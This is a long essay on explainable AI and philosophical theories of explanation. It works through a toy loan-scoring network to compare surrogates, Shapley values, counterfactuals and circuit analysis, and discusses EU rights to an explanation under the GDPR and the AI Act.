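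Rudin's argument is much stronger against imitations. Part of it applies even when an imitation matches the model's outputs, because the imitation can still rely on different features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a secret model that courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model in which race was important. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so its importance in the imitation didn't show that COMPAS relied on it.

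*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an approximate explanation is acceptable if people know where it departs from the model. The bank can find some of these departures by running the network and the imitation on the same application, but comparing outputs won't reveal all of them. Both the network and the income rule in the table refuse our applicant, yet the rule explains the refusal badly because it wrongly implies that paying off debt wouldn't help.

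The same paper argues that interpretable models are simplifications too, in their case of the world. That is a fair point for a scientist who wants to learn about the world, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why a bank refused a loan. If the bank uses a simple rule, that rule determined the decision, even if it describes borrowers badly. If the explanation comes from an imitation of a black box, there is a second gap, between the imitation and the black box that determined the decision.

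### Scoring against the network or against the reader

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* states that an explanation should both make sense to its user and accurately reflect the model. A researcher with an ontic standard compares the explanation with the network's internals, while one with an epistemic standard gives the explanation to someone and measures what they can do with it, as in simulatability tests.

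*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) applies a version of the epistemic standard that does not involve human readers. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose compared with the black box. The black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model trained directly on the data scored 0.900 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the black box and the predictors built from explanations was small, and the paper treats this as a reason to keep an accurate black box and explain it. It acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

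A low score can also result from misreading an explanation. In the same study, the obvious reading of one set of results reversed every local model, and the resulting predictor did worse than always guessing the average, even though nothing was wrong with the explanations themselves.

Comparing an explanation with the network's internals avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how closely they must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose someone explains network A by the surplus unit alone and treats the shortfall unit as always zero. This explanation is right about the surplus unit and the bank's decision for every applicant, but it is right about the shortfall unit and the score for only half of them. So its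 accuracy is 50% or 100% depending on what the researcher wanted to explain, though the network's internals are the same in either case.

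## Does what counts as an explanation depend on who is asking?

The surplus unit alone accounts for every decision that network A leads to, but not for every score, so we can't judge an explanation that mentions only this unit until we know whether the question is about a decision or a score. Bas van Fraassen made this dependence on the question central to his theory of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Earlier philosophers had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and van Fraassen added a third term, the context in which someone asks.

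According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and Salmon thought that explanation had a core that didn't depend on anyone's interests or background, and van Fraassen denied this. Neither Hempel nor Salmon denied that audiences matter. An explanation of how the sun bends starlight, for example, may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson.

### A question in three parts

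In van Fraassen's theory, we can write a why-question as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The topic P is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class X contains P and the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation R determines what kind of information the asker wants. An answer has the form "P rather than the rest of X because A", where A bears the relation R to P and X.

Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped when another is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may want the cause of the warping, or its purpose, if the shape has a function in a power station.

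Van Fraassen also gives rules for judging answers. P and A must be true, and the other members of X must be false. A should favor P, meaning that it raises P's probability against the alternatives, and should compare well with other answers to the same question. An answer is worse if another one screens it off, as income and debt screen off a postcode.

Whether an answer favors the topic can depend on what the asker already knows. For someone who knows nothing else about our applicant, learning that the applicant's debt is 4 lowers the probability of refusal from 68% to 60%, so it is a bad answer. For someone who already knows that the applicant's income is 5, the same fact raises the probability from 70% to 100%, which makes it a good answer.

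In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein treated explaining as an act someone performs to make something understandable to an audience. A bank that sends a rejected applicant a file of its model's weights to discourage further questions would not be explaining anything in this sense, even if every number were correct.

### Three people ask about the refusal

The applicant, the bank's auditor and an engineer might all ask why the network treated this application as it did. The table gives one version of each person's question, with an answer.

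| | Applicant | Auditor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic P | The bank refused my loan. | The bank refused this applicant. | Network A gave a score of 1. |
| Contrast class X | The bank refused my loan; the bank approved it. | The bank refused this applicant; the bank refused the neighbor with an income of 5 and a debt of 2. | Network A gave a score of 1, or any other score from −10 to 10. |
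| Relevance relation R | A states a fact about my finances that, if different, would have led to approval. | A states a rule the bank applies to everyone, and the facts it applies to. | A states the values inside the network that produced the score. |
| Answer A | At your income, the bank approves debts of up to 3, and yours is 4. | The bank refuses every surplus below 2. The applicant's surplus is 1 and the neighbor's is 3. | The surplus unit had the value 1 and the shortfall unit 0, and the output unit subtracted the second from the first. |

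None of these answers would satisfy all three people. The auditor can't learn from the applicant's answer that the debt limit rises to 7 for someone with an income of 9. The auditor's answer holds for both networks, so the engineer can't learn from it how network A computed the score.

Much of this variation is compatible with the traditional accounts. Hempel could easily accept that people want different facts explained, or the same fact contrasted with different alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the real disagreement is about whether an answer's success as an explanation still depends on a person's interests once they have fully specified what they want explained.

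Van Fraassen tells a story that suggests that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A tower's height ordinarily explains the length of its shadow, but in the story someone built the tower that high so that it would cast a shadow of that length. The shadow then seems to explain the height. Critics, including Kitcher and Salmon, reply that the builder's desire for such a shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. The same reply works for the loan example. Suppose someone who owes 4 learns the bank's rule and takes on extra work until their income reaches 6, because they want a score of 2. We might say that they earn 6 because of the score, but they wanted that score before the network had calculated anything. The new context introduces a different cause, their desire for the score, without reversing the direction of explanation.

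The table doesn't support the stronger claim either. The auditor and the engineer could both ask why the score was 1 rather than −4 and accept different answers, but only because one is asking about the input-output function and the other about the internal computation. Their interests determine which question they ask, but whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the network.

### If anything can be relevant

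Kitcher and Salmon made a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements, some relation makes one an explanation of the other. They imagined a relation of "astral influence", through which the positions of the stars and planets explain the time of someone's death.

We can construct an astral explanation of the refusal too. Suppose someone answers that Jupiter was in Gemini when the bank ran the network, and that whenever Jupiter is in Gemini, the bank refuses every applicant with a surplus below 2. If Jupiter was in Gemini then, this answer is true, because the bank refuses such applicants wherever Jupiter is. It also raises the probability of refusal to 100% for anyone who knows the applicant's surplus. The bank's ordinary rule would screen off Jupiter's position, but van Fraassen's rules compare an answer only with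 other answers to the same question, and the ordinary rule doesn't answer the astral question because it isn't an astral fact.

A pragmatist can reply that the context of a scientific question includes current scientific knowledge, which rules out astral influence, including Jupiter's. But this reply makes a scientific explanation little more than whatever scientists currently accept as relevant. It also gives no guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something, as researchers do in XAI. They can agree that a credit card has a conditional Shapley value of 0.2 and that the model never uses it, yet disagree about whether the card belongs in an explanation.

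Another reply is that it is unfair to blame van Fraassen for not supplying a general relevance relation, since nobody has found one that works. That is a reasonable defense against philosophers whose own theories have failed, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which explanations to reject. A pragmatist could also restrict the relevance relation R to relations such as causal dependence. This would exclude the explanation that cites Jupiter, but the pragmatist would then have to use a rival account to define the relation.

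### Letting the user choose

The best-known argument in XAI for studying audiences is Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on how people explain things to one another. Miller emphasized that people want contrastive explanations, and noted that it may be hard to find out which contrast someone has in mind. Carlos Zednik has analyzed the questions that different stakeholders ask about AI systems, and Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson have defended "explanatory pragmatism" for medical AI.

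Studying people doesn't necessarily lead to a different standard for each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people shared some general preferences. Tania Lombrozo found that they preferred explanations citing relationships that stay the same when circumstances change, much as Woodward's account recommends. Lien and Cheng studied outcomes with a single candidate cause and found that people preferred to describe it at the level that maximizes

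Δp = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

For the bank's refusals, "a debt above 3" gives 82% − 35%, or 47 percentage points, while "a surplus below 2" gives 100. If these preferences carry over to loans, people should prefer "a surplus below 2", which is also the description proportional to the effect.

*Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) turns van Fraassen's theory into a procedure for designing XAI methods. It proposes that designers first find out which relevance relation R the user has in mind, instead of starting, as they usually do, from a familiar type of explanation such as a linear model or a decision tree. The designer must then build an explainer that produces such explanations for a given network and input, or show that this is impossible. For example, a chemist using a network that classifies molecules might want to know which part of a molecule mattered.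 R is then the relation between a part and the whole, and an existing method searches for a small substructure that carries a lot of information about the network's output.

They don't expect the approach to work everywhere. It suits forensic, medical and scientific users who already have a rough idea of what they would accept as an explanation, but a refused loan applicant may have no such idea. It also leaves the relevance objection unanswered, because it lets the user choose R.

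A further difficulty is that Naik and Turán use Giovanni Boniolo's version of the theory, which requires an answer to be valid and plausible in the asker's context, whereas van Fraassen required it to be true. An engineer who has just worked on network B might find it plausible that network A also adds 10 and then subtracts it, which is false. Naik and Turán want the explainer to approximate the network accurately around the input in question, but this false description could meet that requirement too.

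### Explaining a decision by reasons

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, focuses on people who want to judge whether a decision about them was justified. When a city council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what the council believed and wanted, not what happened in the councillors' brains. The explanation might be that the council wanted to protect nearby parks and thought tall buildings would spoil them. Zerilli argues that if such explanations are good enough for officials' decisions, they should normally be good enough for the decisions of machines that replace those officials.

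Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a chess computer by treating it as a rational player who wants to win. This doesn't require the machine to literally have beliefs. In a network that scores prisoners seeking parole, the inputs and the generalizations learned in training play the role of beliefs, and the task of assigning risk scores plays the role of a desire. The network might have learned, for example, that prisoners over 21 whose offense rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk. If it also relied on a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, knowing this would be enough to challenge the score, without any account of the network's hidden layers.

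According to Zerilli, an explanation of this kind is often sufficient if it is brief enough to understand and predicts the network's outputs much better than chance. It can be highly idealized and need not describe the underlying computation. Zerilli allows for exceptional cases that need a deeper explanation.

These two conditions are too weak. An explanation that cites the applicant's postcode is brief and can predict many refusals, but if postcode didn't cause the refusal, an applicant who believed the explanation would accuse the bank of the wrong thing. Zerilli does require an explanation to cite factors that actually affected the decision, and relies on prediction to check this. That check requires counterfactual tests, not just predictions about actual applicants.

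### What the law requires

European judges have had to decide what a customer who is refused a contract is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused someone a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, even though the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the European judges what this meant in practice.

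In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must tell a customer whose credit it assessed automatically. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not concise or intelligible enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

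Woodward's account comes closest to this ruling, because the customer should learn how the result depends on their data. "The bank subtracts your debt from your income and refuses anything below 2, so it would have approved a debt of 3" would probably be enough, whether the bank used network A or B. A list of weights would not be enough, although Erasmus and colleagues would accept a derivation from it as an explanation. The customer must be able to understand the answer, which is a pragmatic condition, but the words "actually applied" also require the answer to be true. The postcode explanation would therefore fail, no matter how many refusals it predicted.

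The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. When an organization bases a decision on such a system's output, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses in Annex III.

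Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as the date from which the Act applies generally. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the rules for Annex III systems in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right against it before December 2027.

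Article 86 comes closest to the pragmatic account. It specifies a topic and an audience, but no contrast, and it leaves open what makes an explanation meaningful. A bank might try to comply by telling our applicant that a network scored the application and that the low score was the main element of the decision. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The bank's answer would fail that standard, because the applicant couldn't tell from it whether the network had used the wrong figure for their debt.

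## Should explainable AI aim at explanation or at understanding?

People can use an explanation to challenge a decision only if they understand the explanation, but an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. A derivation of the decision from all of a large network's weights might be too long for anyone to follow. Peter Lipton argued that people can also understand something without having an explanation of it. Mars sometimes seems to move backward across the night sky, and someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see why without being able to put the reason into words. This example supports Lipton's claim only if an explanation has to be something a person could state. On Craver's ontic view, the motion of the planets is itself the explanation, and the viewer has grasped it.

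### What does it take to understand something?

According to Erasmus and colleagues, recent theories commonly hold that understanding requires an explanation and a further condition, which most philosophers take to involve the person who has the explanation. For Michael Strevens, the person must be in a psychological state of "grasping" a correct explanation. Kareem Khalifa also requires grasping, but compares it to scientific knowledge. Henk de Regt requires an explanation that fits the data, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. Beisbart explains in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that de Regt calls a theory intelligible to people who can draw conclusions from it without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that the bank subtracts debt from income can see without arithmetic that borrowing more will never help.

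Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski define understanding by what people can do. Someone who understands a system can tell what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a change they want. This resembles Woodward's requirement for explanations, but it applies to a person instead of a set of statements.

On most of these views, knowing a cause isn't enough for understanding. Páez repeats de Regt's example of a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but can't explain how. To understand the warming, the student would need a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Our applicant would be in the same position if the bank told them only that their debt was too high.

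Alison Hills makes the difference more precise with a list of six abilities, which Beisbart summarizes. People who understand why something happened can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, infer the outcome from the explanation, and supply the explanation when told the outcome. They can also make both inferences in similar cases. An applicant who knows only that their debt was too high would fail in similar cases, because they couldn't work out whether a debt of 3.5 would have been low enough, or why the bank refuses someone with an income of 1 and no debt.

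Hills doesn't require people to know that an explanation is correct, but Beisbart adds that they need some justification for accepting it. An applicant who correctly guessed the subtraction rule could have all six abilities, but would have no good reason to rely on the rule in an appeal.

### What should AI researchers aim for?

Erasmus and colleagues think that AI researchers have confused the two goals. Even if understanding requires an explanation, people who don't understand may still have one. They argue that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. Researchers therefore need "interpretation", which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For network A, this could mean going from the calculation for each hidden unit to "the score is income minus debt".

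Páez wants to replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He first argued for this change of focus in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and he now defines understanding by success in using a system. People can show that they understand a system by predicting it, repairing it, profiting from it or gaming it. There is no single benchmark for understanding, because a doctor and an engineer need to do different things with a system. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding by human abilities.

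Páez recommends a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates the whole network, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. He prefers surrogates to single counterfactuals because a counterfactual tells people how to change an output but not why the change works. He also cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included any tests with users.

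One of his main examples doesn't fit the proposal well. Letham, Rudin and colleagues developed short lists of if-then rules that predict patients' risk of stroke about as accurately as support vector machines, a more opaque kind of model. But they trained the lists directly on patient data and didn't design them to imitate a black box. A hospital could use such a list instead of a black box, as Rudin recommends.

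Maya Krishnan questions whether researchers need either goal. As Erasmus and colleagues report, she argues that trying to define interpretability is misguided because it makes greater transparency look like the only solution to problems that can be solved in other ways. For example, a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination could compare its decisions on applicants from different groups with the same income and debt, without understanding the network. Erasmus and colleagues find it compelling that there are other solutions, but reply that a definition can still be useful.

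In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote makes a similar argument about medicine. Opacity is a problem there insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients or helps doctors make good decisions. One alternative to explaining the model is to establish that it is reliable.

These arguments are convincing when the goal is a result, such as accurate diagnoses or equal treatment, but less so when a customer wants to know how the bank used their data. The European court's ruling on credit assessments gives the customer a right to understand this, and evidence that the network is reliable would not satisfy that right.

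### Can a falsehood help people understand?

If XAI aims at understanding, its explanations might not have to be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require truth, because people who understand something should be able to answer what-if questions about it correctly. Páez objects that this standard is too strict, because many counterfactuals are impossible to verify. He thinks a surrogate only has to be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. But his objection is weak for neural networks, because anyone with access to a network can check what-if questions about its inputs by changing them and running it again.

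Fleisher (2022) makes a better argument in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He responds to critics such as Babic and colleagues, who hold that post-hoc methods provide only "ersatz understanding" because the reasons these methods produce may not be the network's actual reasons. Fleisher accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs, but he argues that it can still provide understanding, because successful scientific models have the same two faults.

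The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Real molecules do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization.

Fleisher argues that idealizations aid understanding in several ways, and that LIME's falsehoods do too. To explain a refusal, LIME creates many altered versions of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model is much simpler than the network. It can also flag irrelevant features by giving them a weight of zero, as the ideal gas law does with the effect of molecular interactions. It focuses on the effects of small changes, which applicants are more likely to be able to make.

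A model may have to leave out some causes that matter in order to focus on one. Vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which sharing benefits the donor because the favor is returned. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the benefit of returning favors easier to see.

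However, flagging depends on the reader. Fleisher says that competent users of a model will recognize an obvious falsehood and infer that the feature doesn't matter. Physicists know that molecules interact, so the gas law doesn't mislead them. But an applicant whose LIME report gives a feature zero weight may not know whether the network ignores that feature or LIME has simplified its effect.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood isn't itself the problem, but objects that Fleisher shows only that XAI methods aim to idealize, not that they succeed. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution contained a failed idealization. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. As a result, farms got too much of the blame, and the institute later removed the assumption.

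Fleisher concedes that current methods may often fail. LIME and SHAP sometimes give different results about which features mattered most, and people can build models for which these methods produce misleading explanations. He argues only that there is no objection in principle to explaining one model with another.

### A debt rule for the loan network

Suppose someone explains the loan network with a surrogate that mentions only debt: refuse if debt is 3 or more, and otherwise approve.

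| Income | Debt | Network's score | Bank's decision | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | refusal | refusal |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | approval | approval |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | approval | refusal |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | refusal | approval |

The rule correctly predicts the outcome for our applicant, in the first row. If applicants are spread evenly over the range, it is correct for 77% of them, compared with 68% for always guessing "refusal".

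Sullivan starts from Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome, and considers three possible tests for separating useful falsehoods from misleading ones. The first, called "map", requires the surrogate and the network to give the same output for every input. The debt rule fails this test because its output differs from the network's for 23% of applicants.

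The second test, "elimination", requires that the network's decision stay the same when we remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, which here means income. But the network needs a number for income, so we have to choose a replacement. The bank still refuses our applicant if we use the average income of 5, but approves the loan if we use 8. It refuses the applicant at 60% of possible incomes, so whether the debt rule passes depends on the replacement we choose.

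The third test, "prob", requires only that a surrogate pass one of the other tests with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan thinks that even a threshold of 80% may be too low to show what caused a decision, although this kind of test could be suitable for finding bugs. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method matched the black box only about 85% of the time.

A much better falsehood is that network A has no shortfall unit. This gets some scores wrong but every decision right, so it passes both map and elimination as an explanation of the bank's decisions. The missing unit is like the missing interactions in the gas law, because leaving it out highlights that it makes no difference to who gets a loan.

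Passing the map test isn't enough, though, because the false claim that network A adds 10 and then subtracts 10 would also pass. Sullivan likewise warns that the test doesn't check whether a surrogate relies on the right features.

The debt rule fails Strevens's standard, but it could still help our applicant. Suppose they can't raise their income and want to know how much debt to pay off. At an income of 5, the rule gives the right decision for every debt except exactly 3, which the bank would approve and the rule would reject. The rule is wrong about income, but the applicant's question holds income fixed. Fleisher's argument about focus supports this use, since the bat model also leaves out real causes.

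The rule misleads if the bank presents it as its policy. The applicant would conclude that earning another 10,000 euros couldn't help, when that would have been enough for approval. They might also suspect the bank of favoritism when it approves a neighbor with an income of 9 and the same debt. The bank could prevent both mistakes by adding "at your income". Whether a falsehood misleads therefore depends on the question people use it to answer and whether they know its limits.

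This also explains why the same simplification can be acceptable for an auditor but not for an applicant. Sullivan accepts counterfactuals that ignore connections between features if the aim is to understand the model, but not if the aim is to advise people. They are especially acceptable for understanding a model that also ignores those connections.

Sullivan suggests that researchers could also combine several imperfect models, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. A second rule, "refuse if income is below 6", would at least show our applicant that income matters. But the two rules give different answers for someone with an income of 9 and a debt of 4, and neither includes a way to choose between them. Sullivan acknowledges that researchers would need a way to weigh conflicting models, and that giving users several explanations can confuse them.

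### The illusion of understanding

People can feel that they understand something when they don't. The philosopher J. D. Trout, whom Beisbart cites, warned that many explanations have given people a satisfying sense of understanding while explaining very little by current standards. If understanding is defined by abilities, researchers can detect this illusion by comparing people's confidence with their performance. In Hong and Roth's experiment, for example, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

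Earlier experiments that Páez describes show that explanations can have limited benefits. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice, and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, and counterfactuals alone helped with neither. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps highlighting the important parts of an image helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. These results show that people lacked an ability, but the illusion also requires them to believe they have it. Someone who can name the decisive factor could easily believe that they understand the system.

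The debt rule could create the same illusion. It is short, it fits the applicant's own case, and it correctly implies that paying off enough debt would lead to approval. An applicant who tested it with other amounts of debt at their current income would almost always find it correct. They would discover the mistake only by testing a higher income.

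## Which accounts do current methods assume, and where do their verdicts conflict?

The rule "refuse if debt is 3 or more" reproduces 77% of the bank's decisions, so it does fairly well when researchers count matching outputs but badly when they check whether it mentions every input the network uses. XAI researchers rarely say which philosophical account of explanation they accept, but they have to choose a test of success, and that commits them to an account. The table matches seven methods with the account that each method's usual test assumes.

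| Method | How researchers usually test it | Account the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | How many of the network's outputs a simple model reproduces | Unificationist |
| Shapley values | Whether the values satisfy axioms, such as adding up to the difference from the baseline | Statistical-relevance (conditional version) or interventionist (interventional version) |
| Counterfactuals | Whether the change reverses the decision, and how small it is | Interventionist, with a contrast as in the pragmatic account |
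| Self-explanations | How much they help someone predict the model's other answers | Covering-law, because Hempel thought explanations could serve as predictions |
| Sparse features | How accurately a few active features reconstruct a layer's activations | Unificationist |
| Circuits | Whether the behavior survives when researchers remove the rest of the network | Interventionist, although researchers claim to describe a mechanism |
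| Causal abstraction | How often the same swap has the same effect in the network and in a simple model | Interventionist |

These matches are approximate. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge doubt that each method corresponds to exactly one account. They would classify some methods that ignore a network's causal structure as functionalist, because these methods explain only what the network can do.

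### Claims and tests that don't match

Circuit researchers claim to show how a network produces a behavior. *Evaluating Explanations* lists three criteria they commonly use. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network. It is complete if the two still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. It is minimal if removing any part changes its behavior, at least after some other parts are gone. Researchers can't always satisfy all three at once.

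For network A's decisions, the surplus unit alone satisfies all three criteria. Every decision is correct when the circuit contains only that unit, and both the circuit and the network refuse everyone when it is removed. The two hidden units together fail minimality, because removing the shortfall unit never changes a decision. But the criteria don't test what a part does, so the results would be just as perfect if someone wrongly claimed that the surplus unit measures only income.

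Researchers want sparse features to capture the concepts a network uses, but they mostly test how well the features reconstruct its activations. If network A had a hidden unit that recorded the postcode without affecting the score, an accurate reconstruction would still need a postcode feature. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a similar problem in real networks, where active features may have little effect on the output, and says that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the features matter causally.

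XAI researchers often call a surrogate model an explanation, while philosophers usually use the word for statements about the causes of something. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating surrogates as tools for deriving such statements. From the debt rule, we could derive the true statement that debt mattered and the false statement that income didn't, and we couldn't tell from the rule's 77% accuracy which one to believe.

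### Three conflicts over one refusal

Networks A and B give every applicant the same score. Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods by several axioms, including implementation invariance, which requires a method to give identical attributions to networks that compute the same function. A method that explained A and B differently would violate this axiom, but one that explained them in the same way would fail the causal-mechanical standard, because it would leave out the hidden units. The two standards are compatible if the first applies to explanations of the function and the second to explanations of the internal computation, but someone who asks "Why did the network refuse this applicant?" hasn't specified which they want explained.

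Shapley values and counterfactuals conflict over the applicant's income. Relative to a baseline applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the applicant's Shapley values are +1 for income and −3 for debt. Raising the income by 1 would have reversed the refusal, as would cutting the debt by 1, but the applicant could easily conclude from the +1 that their income was high enough.

Both explanations are true, because the Shapley values explain why the score was 1 rather than 3, and the counterfactuals explain why it was 1 rather than 2. If we choose the nearest approved application as the baseline, with an income of 5.5 and a debt of 3.5, the Shapley values are −0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt, and the conflict disappears. A baseline with an income of 6 and a debt of 4 would attribute the whole difference to income. We can't choose the baseline by mathematics alone, because the choice depends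 on what the applicant wants to know.

The covering-law and unificationist accounts conflict over the full list of weights. Erasmus and colleagues would accept a derivation of the refusal from all of network A's weights. *Evaluating Explanations* grades the complete record of a network's calculation as accurate, precise and causal, but not unifying, because it treats every input separately. For our applicant, the record gives a surplus of 1, a shortfall of 0 and a score of 1. For a neighbor with the same income and a debt of 2, it gives a surplus of 3, a shortfall of 0 and a score of 3. Neither record includes the single rule that covers both people.

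The paper also denies that the record contains general laws, though it calls the record a formal proof of the output. If the record contains no laws, it fails Hempel's schema too. Even if the formula for ReLU units counts as a law, a unificationist would prefer the subtraction rule.

### When practitioners get two answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to learn how often such conflicts arise in practice. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

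All but one of the participants thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If each lists five features and three appear on both lists, feature agreement is 0.6. Other measures also account for the features' order or signs.

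They applied the measures to six explanation methods, using four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

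Low agreement doesn't always mean that an explanation is wrong. For the refused applicant, LIME gives debt a weight of −1, because each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value for debt, measured against an average applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 5, is +1, because the refused applicant owes less. The signs conflict, but both numbers are correct, and a data scientist who discarded either would lose a fact about the network.

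Later studies have looked for the sources of disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes the disagreement to how methods treat missing features and how they divide up the effects of features that act together. It then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree, which could show an analyst when the choice of method matters. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, examines how explanations vary with the settings of a single method. It also warns that methods can agree and all be wrong.

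That warning applies to the approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanation methods one goal of training a network. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks and doesn't claim that agreement makes them true. A network trained this way may be easier to work with, but the method can't resolve a dispute about a network already in use.

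Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the Shapley values of pairs of models that had made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8% had none of the three in common. In one example, sex was among the top three features for one model but not for the other, so an auditor might suspect discrimination in only one of them.

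The explanations can differ without either being faulty. A bank that refused everyone with an income below 6 would refuse our applicant, as network A does, but for a different reason, so giving the same explanation for both refusals would be worse. The practical problem is that an applicant's explanation may depend on which of several equally acceptable models the bank happened to choose.

### A list of virtues

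Mechanistic explanations conflict as well. Two groups of researchers proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performed an algorithmic task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this case in *Evaluating Explanations*, which proposes an explanatory virtues framework for choosing between competing explanations.

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, an explanation must first be valid, meaning that it meets their definition of a mechanistic explanation, for example by tracing causes step by step. The framework then compares valid explanations on virtues drawn from Bayesian probability theory, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's work on good explanations and Hempel's account of laws. The virtues they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that was unavailable when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

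They define the last of these with the formula

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases hv. "The score is income minus debt" meets this condition, because changing it to "income minus 1.1 times debt" makes it both less accurate and more complex.

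The result can depend on what counts as data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the complete record of a network's calculation is not hard to vary, because a small change to one weight usually makes little difference to the network's performance. If someone lists the surplus unit's income weight as 1.1 instead of 1, the record still predicts our applicant's refusal, now with a score of 1.5. But it also gives the surplus unit's value as 1.5, when the actual value in the network is 1. The record is therefore easy to vary if the data are only decisions, but much harder to vary if they include activations.

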